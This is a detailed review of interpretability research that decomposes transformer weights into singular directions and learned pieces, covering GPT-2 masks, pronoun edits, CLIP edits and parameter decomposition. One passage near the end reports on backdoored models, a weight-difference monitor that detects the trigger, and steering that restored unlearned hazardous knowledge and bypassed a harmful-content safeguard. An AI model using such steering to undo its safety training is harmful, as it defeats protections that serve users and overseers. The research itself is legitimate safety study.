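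The learned masks give a lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or random ones. The paper has no table of this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The advantage over the largest singular values fits the result from *Talking Heads*, where the strongest piece of each inhibition head carried almost none of the signal.

The masks also agree with earlier component-level research. On the indirect object task, the QK masks are highest on average in heads that Wang and colleagues had already placed in the circuit. These include the name movers, the backup heads that take over for ablated name movers, and the "negative" name movers, which lower the correct name's logit. Heads outside the known circuits have masks near zero. Ahmad and colleagues rightly read this as validation of their method. It is also evidence that components matter, because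 the directions this task needs are concentrated in certain heads rather than scattered across all 144.

### Three directions in head 9.6

Ahmad and colleagues then looked at what individual directions do, mostly in QK matrices. Their main example is the name mover head 9.6. For each direction, they computed its term in the attention score for every token in a prompt and looked for a pattern. They number the directions from one in order of strength.

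| Direction | Mask | Proposed function | Typical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.53 | Detects the start of the text | 20–25 times higher for the first token than for later ones |
| S7 | 0.64 | Separates entities from actions | +3.52 for entities, −4.44 for actions |
| S28 | 0.97 | Detects prominent entities | 4 to 6 for the first mention of a name |

For example, in "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", S7 scores "Jerry" at 2.87 and "Mary" at 2.78, but "went" at −4.33 and "gave" at −4.17. S7 raises attention to the people and lowers attention to what they do. S28 has the highest mask value of the three, although 27 directions in the matrix are stronger.

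Directions similar to S1 also appear in heads 9.9, 10.0, 9.1 and 5.5, where they respond to the first token whatever the prompt's task or topic. This fits Franco and Crovella's finding that nearly identical control signals are behind attention sinks in many heads.

The evidence that S28 tracks entity salience is less clear. Its score is 5.22 on the first "Kevin" in a prompt and 2.07 on the second, which Ahmad and colleagues interpret as sensitivity to how prominent a name is. But it also scores 2.92 to 3.85 on "and", higher than on a repeated "Kevin", and 1.93 on "to", which a direction that detected entities would not do. In these prompts "and" is next to the first two names, so S28 may respond partly to position or sentence structure, and the label "entity salience" describes only some of its behaviour.

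The three directions in head 9.6 may represent only two functions, though Ahmad and colleagues present the head as carrying out several independent computations. S1 seems to be a separate function, but S7 and S28 could be two parts of one function, because both help the head attend to names, which Wang and colleagues had already identified as its job. Kissane and colleagues' head 10.2, which copies digits and also completes picture links, is a clearer example of a head with unrelated jobs.

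The other heads in the indirect object circuit show a similar mix of clear and doubtful cases. In head 9.9, direction S16 scores the second mention of a name 2.31 lower on average than the first, as one would expect in the head that receives the inhibition signal. In head 10.0, S6 favours names and places such as "Melissa" and "zoo", while S3 gives negative scores to words like "a" and "the". S20 supposedly favours the correct name, but it does so in only 54–59% of cases, and guessing between two names would be right 50% of the time.

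### Directions that look relevant but get a mask near zero

On the Greater-Than task, a head has to find the last two digits of the first year, such as the 14 in 1314. Ahmad and colleagues list six directions of head 9.1 that give these digits high scores:

| Direction in head 9.1 | Average score on the year's digits | Prompts where the digits score highest | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| S31 | 7.09 | 100% | 1.00 |
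| S3 | 4.79 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| S26 | 1.86 | 90.9% | 0.00003 |
| S59 | 2.94 | 81.8% | 1.00 |
| S37 | 4.71 | 81.5% | 1.00 |
| S32 | 3.90 | 72.7% | 1.00 |

S26 picks out the right token more often than all but two of the directions in the table, so a researcher looking for the part of head 9.1 that finds the year would probably have included it. But training switched it off completely and kept three directions that pick out the year less often.

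Part of the explanation is that S26 has the lowest average score, so it adds little to the total. But a low score can't be the only reason, because direction S7 in head 6.9 has a mask of 0.000007 even though its average score is 4.32 and it finds the year in 83.3% of prompts. Redundancy is a likely reason. For example, if two directions in a head each add 5 to the right token's score and ten other tokens score zero, the right token gets 99.95% of the attention with both directions on and about 94% with only one. The second direction adds so little that the penalty removes it. If the two are interchangeable, which one remains is close to arbitrary.

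Other heads compensated in the same way when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers. A mask near zero therefore shows only that the masked model can work without a direction as long as the other kept directions are present, not that the direction is irrelevant to the original model. It is safer to infer that a direction with a high mask is relevant, since its mask stayed high despite the penalty. Both high and low masks are better evidence than scores alone, because S26 shows how easily a pattern in the scores can suggest a role that the model doesn't need.

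### Whether singular directions are the right axes

The method can strengthen or weaken singular directions, but it can't change where they point. If a function lies halfway between two singular directions, the masks have to keep both, along with whatever else they carry. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, and also that they had no formal justification for expecting singular directions to match functions.

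Franco and colleagues have since partly justified the approach for QK matrices by proving a version of their toy-model result. When a head has to respond to just one pair of features, its trained QK matrix has only one singular direction. If all the features are spread evenly through the space, that direction's two singular vectors point exactly along the two features. Otherwise, each vector is Σ⁻¹f, where f is the corresponding feature's direction and the matrix Σ describes how the features are spread.

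If a head should respond to the feature f = (1, 0) but not to g = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives a singular vector along (0.8, −0.6). This vector is perpendicular to g, so g can't trigger the head. It detects f very well, but it is 37 degrees away from the direction along which the model stores f, so steering by adding it to an activation is not the same as adding f.

Franco and colleagues also found alignment when they trained a toy head to respond to 20 pairs of features, out of 100 features in 50 dimensions. All 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors, and training made them perpendicular to the remaining features. Each pair had a different target strength, from 26 down to 7 in steps of one. These differences may matter, because the decomposition isn't unique when two singular values are equal. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, scales all directions equally, so any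 two perpendicular directions can serve as its singular vectors. If a real head uses two functions about equally strongly, its singular vectors may be arbitrary mixtures of the two.

Several other limitations affect how much the GPT-2 results establish:

- The decomposition treats each matrix separately, so it can't find a single function that several heads share, and it doesn't show how a direction in one component affects another. Other methods learn rank-one pieces that need not be perpendicular and can span several heads.
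- One set of masks covers a whole task. Franco and Crovella found that the directions a head uses change with the prompt, and an average over 1,000 prompts can hide such differences.
- All the experiments use GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and simple template tasks. Ahmad and colleagues leave larger models and models trained to follow instructions to future work.

The causal evidence is also uneven. The mask training intervenes on thousands of directions at once, so it can't establish what any single one contributes. On the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues changed a handful of OV directions directly and reversed the model's choice of pronoun. They ran no such test on the directions in head 9.6, and they say that separating causes from correlations remains an open problem. A simple next experiment would be to delete S7 and check whether the head starts attending to verbs.

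### Reading MLP layers one direction at a time

MLP layers contain about half of the 37,000 directions. Ahmad and colleagues show which of these the masks keep, but don't interpret any individually. An MLP layer is also harder to split than an OV matrix, because a non-linear function comes between its two matrices. Suppose one piece of the input matrix contributes 1 to a neuron, another contributes −1, and the function sets negative numbers to zero. Separately the pieces produce 1 and 0, which sum to 1, but together they produce 0. The effects of the pieces therefore don't add up as they do within an OV matrix.

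The usual way to interpret a piece is to multiply its output vector by the unembedding matrix and see whether the top-scoring tokens have a common theme. Beren Millidge and Sid Black did this in 2022 for the singular vectors of OV matrices and other weights, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) recounts. Franco and Crovella credit this early work with showing that singular vectors of OV and MLP matrices are interpretable, but not those of QK matrices. That makes sense, because QK vectors determine which tokens a head attends to and needn't correspond to any word the model might output.

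*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, presented at ICML in 2026, develops the idea for MLP layers. It works with units that each pair a "detector", a singular vector that responds to a pattern in the input, with an "effector", the vector the unit writes when the detector responds. It then estimates how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. Unlike the masks, this method requires no training. In the GPT-2 family, it found the dominant units orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network such as a sparse autoencoder. However, the estimate leaves out effects that pass through later layers, so the highest-ranked units are not necessarily the best ones to edit.

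### Editing singular directions in an image model

The most direct comparison between editing directions and removing whole heads comes from outside language models. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed the OV matrices in the image half of CLIP, a type of model that places images and texts in one shared space. A photo of a beach and the words "ocean beach" are close together in that space. Directions are much easier to label in CLIP than in GPT-2 because researchers can compare a singular vector with the text vectors of more than a million concepts.

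Gentile and colleagues label each vector with a weighted sum of concepts, which they build step by step. At each step they add the concept that best matches the part of the vector that the sum still lacks, with a bonus for concepts related to those already chosen. Taking only the nearest concepts gives incomplete labels. If a vector stands for a red apple, the nearest might all be kinds of apple, and the redness would be lost. The labels for the strongest direction of one head are "pink red", "red telephone" and other reds. Another direction is labeled "two girls", "two combatants" and "comedy duos", so it seems to represent pairs. Even 50 concepts don't reproduce every vector perfectly, but replacing the original vectors with the reconstructions hardly affected the model's ability to classify images.

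The researchers tested edits on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with mismatched backgrounds, such as a land bird in front of water. The model tends to rely on the background. Each of the 4,096 singular vectors in the last four layers had a list of concepts, and a language model rated how closely each list related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers set the singular value to zero for every vector whose list scored at least 3 out of 5.

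| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group of images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove the same number of random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Remove whole heads related to backgrounds | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove directions related to backgrounds | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing the right directions works, and it needs no training or labelled pictures. But removing whole heads achieves most of the same improvement. Removing only directions adds 0.9 points overall and 2.6 points on the worst group. The difference is modest, seemingly because this model concentrates enough of its information about backgrounds in certain heads.

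Other edits had much smaller effects. One was meant to make the model retrieve safe content even when the query was violent or sexual. According to the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*, vectors strongly related to unsafe content get a singular value of 0, while moderately related ones get −1, which reverses what they write. For unsafe text queries, the share of searches that found the matching safe image among the top ten results rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. For unsafe image queries, the corresponding share rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, which was trained for this purpose, reaches 46.3% and 62.3%. Rescaling the singular values to suit a particular classification task improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets, while random rescaling slightly reduced it.

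Gentile and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, training it further on flowers, pets or birds, and compared the weights before and after. In each case, the singular vectors of the OV matrices barely changed. When they decomposed the difference between the old and new weights, most of the directions they found related to the new task. After training on flowers, for example, the top directions matched concepts like "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". Fine-tuning seems to make small, targeted adjustments to directions the model already has, at least in the last four layers of this model and for tasks close to what it had already learned.

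## Switching pronouns by changing a few directions in GPT-2

In the pronoun task, GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence about someone like David or Mary with "he" or "she". Besides using masks, Ahmad and colleagues directly edited a handful of directions from the OV matrices, giving each one the value it normally has on prompts about the other gender. This turned most "he" predictions into "she", but very few "she" predictions into "he". At five times that strength, the edit reversed all of them.

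### How a head's output becomes word preferences

Let z be the weighted average of the residual vectors that a head attends to, with the constant 1 appended for the biases. Splitting the head's OV matrix into singular directions then splits its output too:

output = σ₁(z·v₁)u₁ + σ₂(z·v₂)u₂ + …

The strengths σ and the output directions u are fixed once training ends. Only the numbers z·v, called activations here, depend on the prompt. The prompt therefore determines how far each piece moves the residual stream along its u, and whether forwards or backwards.

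Multiplying u by the unembedding matrix gives one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Ahmad and colleagues call this fixed list of scores a logit receptor. Suppose a receptor scores 0.3 for "he" and −0.1 for "she", and the piece has a strength of 10. An activation of 0.5 then adds 1.5 to the logit of "he" and takes 0.5 off the logit of "she", and an activation of −0.5 does the reverse. (This ignores a normalization step that rescales the residual vector just before the unembedding.)

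This calculation is the usual one for interpreting singular directions, under a new name. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) used it to find the concepts that a head promotes. The sign of an activation means nothing by itself, because reversing both u and v leaves the piece unchanged. A negative activation is therefore informative only once you know which words the positive end promotes. Because the sign is arbitrary, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the two ends of each singular vector as separate features.

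### Directions for "he", "she" and "they"

Ahmad and colleagues list eight OV directions whose receptors favour pronouns. L9.H7.SV1 is singular vector 1 of head 9.7. Numbering starts from zero in this experiment, so this is the head's second-strongest piece. The "swing" in the table is the strength multiplied by the difference between the two average activations. It measures how much further the piece moves the residual stream on one kind of prompt than on the other.

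| Direction | Words favoured | Strength | Activation, "he" prompts | Activation, "she" prompts | Swing | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9.H7.SV1 | his, he, himself | 8.87 | +0.115 | −0.453 | 5.04 | 1.00 |
| L11.H8.SV6 | his, him, he | 6.52 | +0.134 | −0.412 | 3.56 | 1.00 |
| L10.H9.SV0 | her, she, herself | 9.15 | −0.273 | +0.652 | 8.46 | 1.00 |
| L10.H9.SV1 | her, she, herself | 7.87 | −0.241 | +0.512 | 5.93 | 0.82 |
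| L11.H7.SV0 | herself, her, hers | 22.07 | +0.755 | +0.774 | 0.42 | 0.000013 |
| L9.H7.SV0 | their, they | 9.23 | −0.334 | −0.174 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| L6.H3.SV30 | they, them, their | 4.64 | −0.196 | −0.114 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| L11.H8.SV23 | their, they | 4.32 | −0.278 | −0.143 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

Unlike the other directions in the table, L11.H7.SV0 has almost the same average activation for both genders. The difference of 0.019 is about as large as the normal variation between prompts, and the direction moves the stream about 17 units towards "her" and "herself" whether the prompt is about David or Mary. Someone choosing directions by strength and top tokens would still pick it first, because it has by far the largest strength in the table and its words are clearly feminine.

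This explains the near-zero mask. Masking out an OV direction replaces its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt, here presumably a prompt about a person of the other gender. L11.H7.SV0 has nearly the same activation on both prompts, so masking it has almost no effect. The mask shows that the direction doesn't help to tell the genders apart, but the direction may still matter to the output. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test deleting it, which would remove a large push towards feminine words from every prompt.

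A small swing can't be the whole explanation, though, because L6.H3.SV30 has an even smaller swing, 0.38, and its mask is 1.00. One possible reason is that several later layers can use the output of a head in layer 6, while a head in layer 11 has only one MLP layer after it.

### Swapping the activations

To edit a prompt, Ahmad and colleagues run the model as usual, measure the activation a of each chosen direction at the last token, and look up a′, its average activation on prompts about the other gender. They then add this vector to the residual stream, where s is a scale that they set:

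s · σ(a′ − a)u

On a typical "he" prompt, the direction L9.H7.SV1 has an activation of 0.115. This is multiplied by the direction's strength of 8.87, so it moves the stream about 1.02 units along an output direction that favours "he" and "his". At the average "she" activation of −0.453, it would move the stream 4.02 units the other way. The edit at scale 1 adds −5.04 units, which is the change from the typical "he" value to the typical "she" value. At scale 20, it adds about −101 units, far more than the direction ever contributes on real prompts.

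These numbers are distances in the residual stream, and the logits change by less. Swapping only the masculine directions on "he" prompts lowers the logit difference between "he" and "she" by about 1 for each unit of scale.

The experiment used 150 "he" prompts and 156 "she" prompts. Each cell below shows the correct pronoun's average logit minus the opposite pronoun's, followed by the share of correct predictions that flipped to the opposite pronoun.

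| Directions swapped | Prompts | Unedited | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 5 | Scale 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gender directions | "he" | +2.53 | −1.10 (83.5%) | −3.82 (100%) | −11.80 (100%) | −42.31 (100%) |
| All gender directions | "she" | +2.84 | +1.01 (4.7%) | −1.73 (67.0%) | −9.87 (100%) | −40.82 (100%) |
| Masculine only | "he" | +2.53 | +0.60 (8.9%) | −0.44 (43.0%) | −3.53 (100%) | −18.15 (100%) |
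| Feminine only | "she" | +2.84 | +2.05 (2.8%) | +0.35 (12.3%) | −4.75 (99.1%) | −27.59 (100%) |

In the main text, Ahmad and colleagues write that these edits flip pronoun predictions "with perfect accuracy". This is true when all the directions are swapped at scale 5 or above, but at natural strength more than 95% of the "she" predictions did not change.

The flip rates also cover only prompts where the model predicted the right pronoun before the edit. The percentages are consistent with 79 of the 150 "he" prompts and 106 of the 156 "she" prompts. On most of the rest, the model apparently preferred some other word.

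A few predictions moved the wrong way. GPT-2 mistakenly predicted "he" on some "she" prompts, and at scale 5, the edit meant to push "she" prompts towards "he" changed a third of these mistaken predictions to "she". The percentages fit only six such prompts, so probably two predictions changed. This may have happened because the edit aims at a fixed average. If a prompt's activation is already more masculine than the "he" average, the edit moves it back towards "she", and a large scale moves it further.

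### Why "she" was harder to flip

Going from scale 1 to scale 2 lowers the logit difference by 2.72 on "he" prompts and by 2.74 on "she" prompts, so the directions have nearly the same effect on both. This suggests that the rates of 83.5% and 4.7% don't mean "she" is harder to shift than "he" in GPT-2.

An edit of size zero should leave the model's original logit difference unchanged. Puzzlingly, extending the trend back to zero gives 1.62 for "he" prompts, where the unedited model has 2.53, and 3.75 for "she" prompts, where it has 2.84. Both values are off by 0.91 in favour of "she", and the two partial swaps are off by about the same amount in the same direction.

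The edited runs therefore seem to include a shift of about 0.9 toward "she", regardless of which directions change or by how much. A bias term included in one calculation but not the other could cause this, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. Without the shift, natural-strength swaps would leave both kinds of prompt close to a tie, at about −0.2 for "he" and +0.1 for "she", and most of the asymmetry would disappear. There is also an unexplained discrepancy in the partial swaps at scale 20, where a summary table in the paper gives changes of −21.38 and −19.93 but the figures above imply −20.68 and −30.43.

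At scale 2, the logit difference on "she" prompts averages −1.73 with a standard deviation of 0.61, so "he" must have outranked "she" on at least 89% of them. But only 67% of the "she" predictions counted as flipped, presumably because a third word ranked highest on some prompts.

The natural-strength results also give a rough estimate of how much these directions contribute to the model's choice of pronoun. The logit of "he" minus the logit of "she" averages +2.53 on "he" prompts and −2.84 on "she" prompts, a gap of 5.37. Swapping all the directions moves this difference by 3.63 on "he" prompts and by 1.83 on "she" prompts. The average of the two shifts, which cancels out the unexplained constant, is 2.73, or about half the gap. That is a large share for a few directions out of 37,000, but the other half must come from elsewhere in the model, which is why reversing every prediction took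 more than natural strength.

The effects also add up. Per unit of scale, the masculine directions contribute about 1.04 and the feminine ones about 1.70, for a total of 2.74. Their ratio is close to that of their swings in the first table. Ahmad and colleagues don't list every direction they swapped, but these figures suggest that the four clearly gendered ones account for nearly all of the effect.

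### What an edit at the last layer can't test

Ahmad and colleagues add the edit to the final residual stream, after the last layer. If the output of head 9.7 itself changed, layers 10 and 11 would receive the change and could strengthen or cancel it. Such compensation can be strong, as it was when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers. The pronoun experiment excludes these later effects and measures only what the directions contribute directly to the logits.

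This also makes the large-scale results less impressive than they look. At the last layer, subtracting enough of a vector that favours "he" is almost guaranteed to lower the logit of "he". You could get the same reversal by adding the unembedding vector for "she" and subtracting the one for "he", without knowing anything about how GPT-2 chooses pronouns. The scale 1 results are better evidence because that edit uses only values the directions take on real prompts.

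The stated aim was to change the pronoun and leave other computations intact, but the experiment doesn't test whether they stayed intact. The code records a logit for "they", but the paper doesn't report it, and there are no results for other words. The experiment also doesn't compare the edit with one of the same size along random directions. It tests only the next word after a tag like "isn't", so it doesn't show whether the edit would keep pronouns consistent over a paragraph, or whether the paragraph would still make sense at scale 5.

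Other researchers have edited singular vectors inside the network, where later layers can respond to the change. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines models that can still return to an old answer after someone has overwritten the stored fact. Removing selected singular vectors of the attention heads' output matrices while the model ran made the old answer less likely and the new one more likely. By contrast, *HeadEdit* (2026) corrects behaviour at the output, with arithmetic much like that of logit receptors. Each component of the correction has a fixed pattern of vocabulary scores, and a coefficient computed from the prompt sets the component's size and sign.

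### Larger models

The pronoun edit uses a fixed singular direction and a new value for it. Work on larger models has mostly kept one of these and changed the other, so it does not directly repeat the experiment.

The simplest variant leaves all the singular vectors alone and changes only their strengths. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, did this to the MLP matrices of five Llama and Qwen models trained to follow instructions, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. If g is the geometric mean of a matrix's singular values, they replace each value σ with:

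g(σ/g)^(1+α)

A positive α makes the strong directions stronger and the weak ones weaker, and a negative α brings their strengths closer together. For example, with values of 4 and 1, g is 2, and an α of 0.2 changes the values to about 4.6 and 0.87.

The effects varied by model and test. Llama 3.1 8B's score on grade-school maths problems rose from 32.4% to 55.1% at α = −0.15 when it was told to answer without showing its reasoning, but scores for several other combinations of model and test barely changed. Larger positive values of α tended to harm language understanding and deduction. Luan and colleagues report results for whichever α scored best on each test, so the reported gains are somewhat inflated. Because the method rescales every direction in a matrix at once, it can't target a specific behaviour as the pronoun edit does.

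*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an even blunter replacement, in which a post-trained model gets the singular values of its base model, multiplied by a constant. This acts like a temperature setting, making the model's choices more or less decisive while preserving the meaning of what it has learned. If singular values mostly control decisiveness, the content has to be in the singular vectors.

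*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) comes closer to steering one behaviour. It decomposes the attention and MLP matrices that write to the residual stream, and selects pieces that are strong and vary with the task. It then learns how much to change each piece's strength and how to rotate the input vectors, while keeping the output vectors fixed. A control applies these changes in the direction of honesty at one setting and reverses them at the opposite setting.

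Clark trains this on 800 pairs of short prompts that differ only in whether they begin with "You are honest" or "You are dishonest". The training rewards opposite shifts in the activations at the two settings and penalizes large changes in next-word probabilities. The test uses 1,360 yes-or-no moral dilemmas. A score out of 100 rises when answers change in the intended direction. It falls when they change in the wrong direction, or when answers change on 40 control questions on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours.

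| Model | Score, AntiPaSTO | Score, simple prompting | Honesty answers changed by AntiPaSTO | Control answers changed by AntiPaSTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 29.9% | 47.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.9 | 17.2 | 51.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.7 | 8.3 | 36.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 19.9 | 12.9% | 50.6% |
| OLMo3-Instruct (7B) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.5% | 20.6% |

The approach can change the answers of models a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, but it isn't reliable or precise. It failed on Llama and had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned version of OLMo. The figures for the 12B, 14B and Llama models come from the best of several exploratory runs, and most starting points failed. (Another table in the paper gives prompting on Qwen3-14B a score of 0.0 instead of 8.3.) In every row, steering changed a larger share of the control answers than of the honesty answers,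 which is hard to reconcile with a direction that represents only honesty.

Clark's ablations give the most direct evidence on whether singular directions are the right unit. On Gemma-3-1B, the full method averaged 21.4 in this set of runs. It scored 10.7 without the learned changes in strength and 0.2 without the rotation, though the last figure comes from only two runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Clark reports "some improvement" from changing strengths alone, so fixed directions may still be of some use. Clark attributes their weakness to the model's original directions not lining up with the task. The masks on GPT-2 are also restricted to the model's original directions. In *AntiPaSTO*, the decomposition is a good starting point for finding a direction, but training is still needed to find it.

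The most successful use of unmodified singular vectors in larger models takes them from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) decomposes this difference and keeps the top 20 singular vectors from each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix. While the model runs, the method monitors how closely the model's activations align with each vector and flags anything outside the range seen so far. In models with a backdoor (a secret phrase that switches off the safety training), the method caught 93% to 100% of the outputs that used the phrase, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts.

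The same vectors can also steer the model. When an activation is flagged, directional ablation along the vector moves the model back towards its behaviour before fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan also used steering to partly restore hazardous knowledge that the chat model Zephyr-RMU had been trained to forget. On another model, trained to block harmful content, steering bypassed the protection 82% of the time.

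What fine-tuning added is easier to find in the weight difference than in the full weights, because the difference contains little else. Gentile and colleagues' results on fine-tuned CLIP models are consistent with this. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their detector to the singular vectors of the full weights instead of the weight difference, it was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

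## Directions that span several heads: decomposing and editing a small model's weights

Ahmad and colleagues' masks only work with fixed singular directions and treat each head separately. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, removed both restrictions in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split a small language model's weight matrices into rank-one pieces learned through training. The pieces in the attention layers usually span several heads. They then rewrote one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons such as ":)" as the surprised face ":o".

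### Learned pieces instead of singular directions

Bushnaq and colleagues call each piece a parameter subcomponent. Like a singular direction, it reads along one direction v and writes along another direction u, and the pieces add up to the matrix:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here neither the v's nor the u's have to be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. This matters if the model stores features in superposition. Suppose a two-dimensional space holds three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, and a matrix reads each feature and writes it back along the same direction. The three pieces add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix. Singular value decomposition can't recover the three original directions, because it splits that matrix into only two pieces, and since these are equally strong, any two perpendicular directions give a valid decomposition.

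In this example, any other three directions 120 degrees apart add up to the same matrix, so the weights alone can't determine which decomposition is right. To choose one, Bushnaq and colleagues run the model on text and search for pieces that are unnecessary on most inputs.

Subcomponents can span several heads because an attention layer stores the query matrices of all its heads as one stacked matrix. The model in this study has six heads per layer with 128 dimensions each, so the write vector of a query subcomponent has 768 numbers, 128 for each head. If the numbers for several heads are large, the subcomponent affects where all of those heads attend. One could also apply singular value decomposition to the stacked matrix, but Merullo and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues treated each head separately.

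| | Singular directions | Parameter subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Direct calculation from the weights | Training on text |
| Number per matrix | At most its smaller dimension | Any limit the researcher sets |
| Angles between them | Always 90 degrees | Any |
| Basis for choosing them | Strength within the matrix | Effect on the model's output |
| Same result every time | Yes, unless strengths are equal | Not guaranteed |

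The method is the third in a series. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which set the goal of splitting a network into simple pieces that are faithful to its weights, with only a few in use at a time. Each piece took up as much memory as the whole network, which made the method impractical for anything but toy models. Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, reduced the memory needed by using rank-one pieces. It added a second network that predicts which pieces are needed for an input, and tested the predictions by removing the other pieces in random amounts. A Goodfire post, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, compares this to pulling blocks out of a Jenga tower without toppling it. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds a search for the most damaging removals.

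### Four requirements and their penalties

In a good decomposition, each subcomponent is simple, and together they add up to the original weights. Any one input needs only a few of them, and the rest can be removed in any combination. Training encourages these properties by minimizing a weighted sum of five penalties.

Making the parts add up to the original weights is the easiest requirement to meet. A remainder matrix, Δ, holds whatever a matrix's subcomponents don't reproduce, so the total is exact by definition. A penalty on the squared size of Δ keeps it small.

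Bushnaq and colleagues use a second network, the causal importance function, to estimate which subcomponents are necessary. It takes the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at each token position. If g is 0, removing the subcomponent partly or completely at that position should not change the model's output, and if g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. To keep the number of necessary subcomponents low, training penalizes the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions, where p is a positive constant. Unlike the masks on GPT-2, which apply to a whole task, causal importance can change from one token to the next.

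The third requirement, which Bushnaq and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness, is the strictest. Each subcomponent gets a mask m that can take any value from g to 1, so a subcomponent with g = 0 may be fully on, fully off or anything in between. The KL divergence between the masked and original models' outputs should stay small for every combination of masks.

Bad decompositions can pass the much easier test of removing all the unnecessary pieces at once and checking the output. Suppose piece A adds 5 to the logit of "she" and piece B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the easy test counts both as unnecessary. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, so under the strict test both pieces matter.

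A more extreme case is a decomposition that works as a lookup table. Someone could invent a separate piece for each training text, design it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and assign it a causal importance of 0 on every other text. Switching on only the "important" piece would then reproduce the model's output on every training text, even though the pieces would have nothing to do with how the model works. This decomposition fails the strict test because the test also switches on pieces that belong to other texts, and these ruin the output.

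Thousands of masks have too many combinations to test them all, so training uses two samples, with a penalty for each. One sample is random. The other is adversarial, produced by a search that starts from some set of masks and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that increases the divergence most.

Using rank-one matrices partly keeps the pieces simple, but a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs. The last penalty discourages this by increasing the penalty per use for pieces that are used often. Each use adds log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of times the piece is used in the batch. If one piece does two jobs that each occur at 8 positions, it has 16 uses and a penalty of 16 × log₂ 17, or about 65. Splitting the jobs between two pieces lowers the total to 16 × log₂ 9, or about 51. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a piece's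 computation is, and that this penalty is only one possible substitute.

### How closely the pieces reproduce the model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on The Pile, a large public text collection, and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these are "alive", meaning their average causal importance is above one millionth. At a typical token position, 205 of the alive subcomponents (about 2%) have a causal importance above zero.

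Singular value decomposition would give up to 18,432 directions for the same matrices. The decomposition can learn more pieces than that, but only about half that number ended up in use. The difference is largest in layer 1 (the second layer), where the query matrix is 768 by 768 but has only 15 live subcomponents. The rest of that matrix consists of pieces that the causal importance function almost never marks as necessary, plus the remainder.

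The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks, with the remainder Δ always left out. Loss measures how little probability the model gives to the token that comes next, so lower is better. The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
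| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random values between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% for the correct token, and 2.94 to 5.3%. The second measure looks much worse because loss falls slowly late in training, so even a tiny rise undoes a lot of training. Switching off all the supposedly unnecessary pieces raises the loss by 0.22 compared with leaving them on, so together they still contribute something. If they did nothing, the first four rows would be almost identical.

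A bigger problem is that removing some combinations of "unnecessary" pieces wrecks the output, which the third requirement was supposed to rule out. After 20 steps of the adversarial search for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.83, which means that the masked model typically gives a token about 44% of the probability the original gave it. The divergence grows to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67.

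Bushnaq and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a decomposition to be perfectly robust. Overlapping pieces always interfere with each other slightly, and a long enough search can find a combination of removals whose interference adds up enough to change the output. They suggest testing whether the decomposition survives the removals that someone might actually want to make. This is a sensible standard for editing, since an editor isn't looking for the worst possible combination. It is less satisfactory for the goal of combining explanations of individual prompts into an explanation of the whole model, and they don't know how much robustness that would take.

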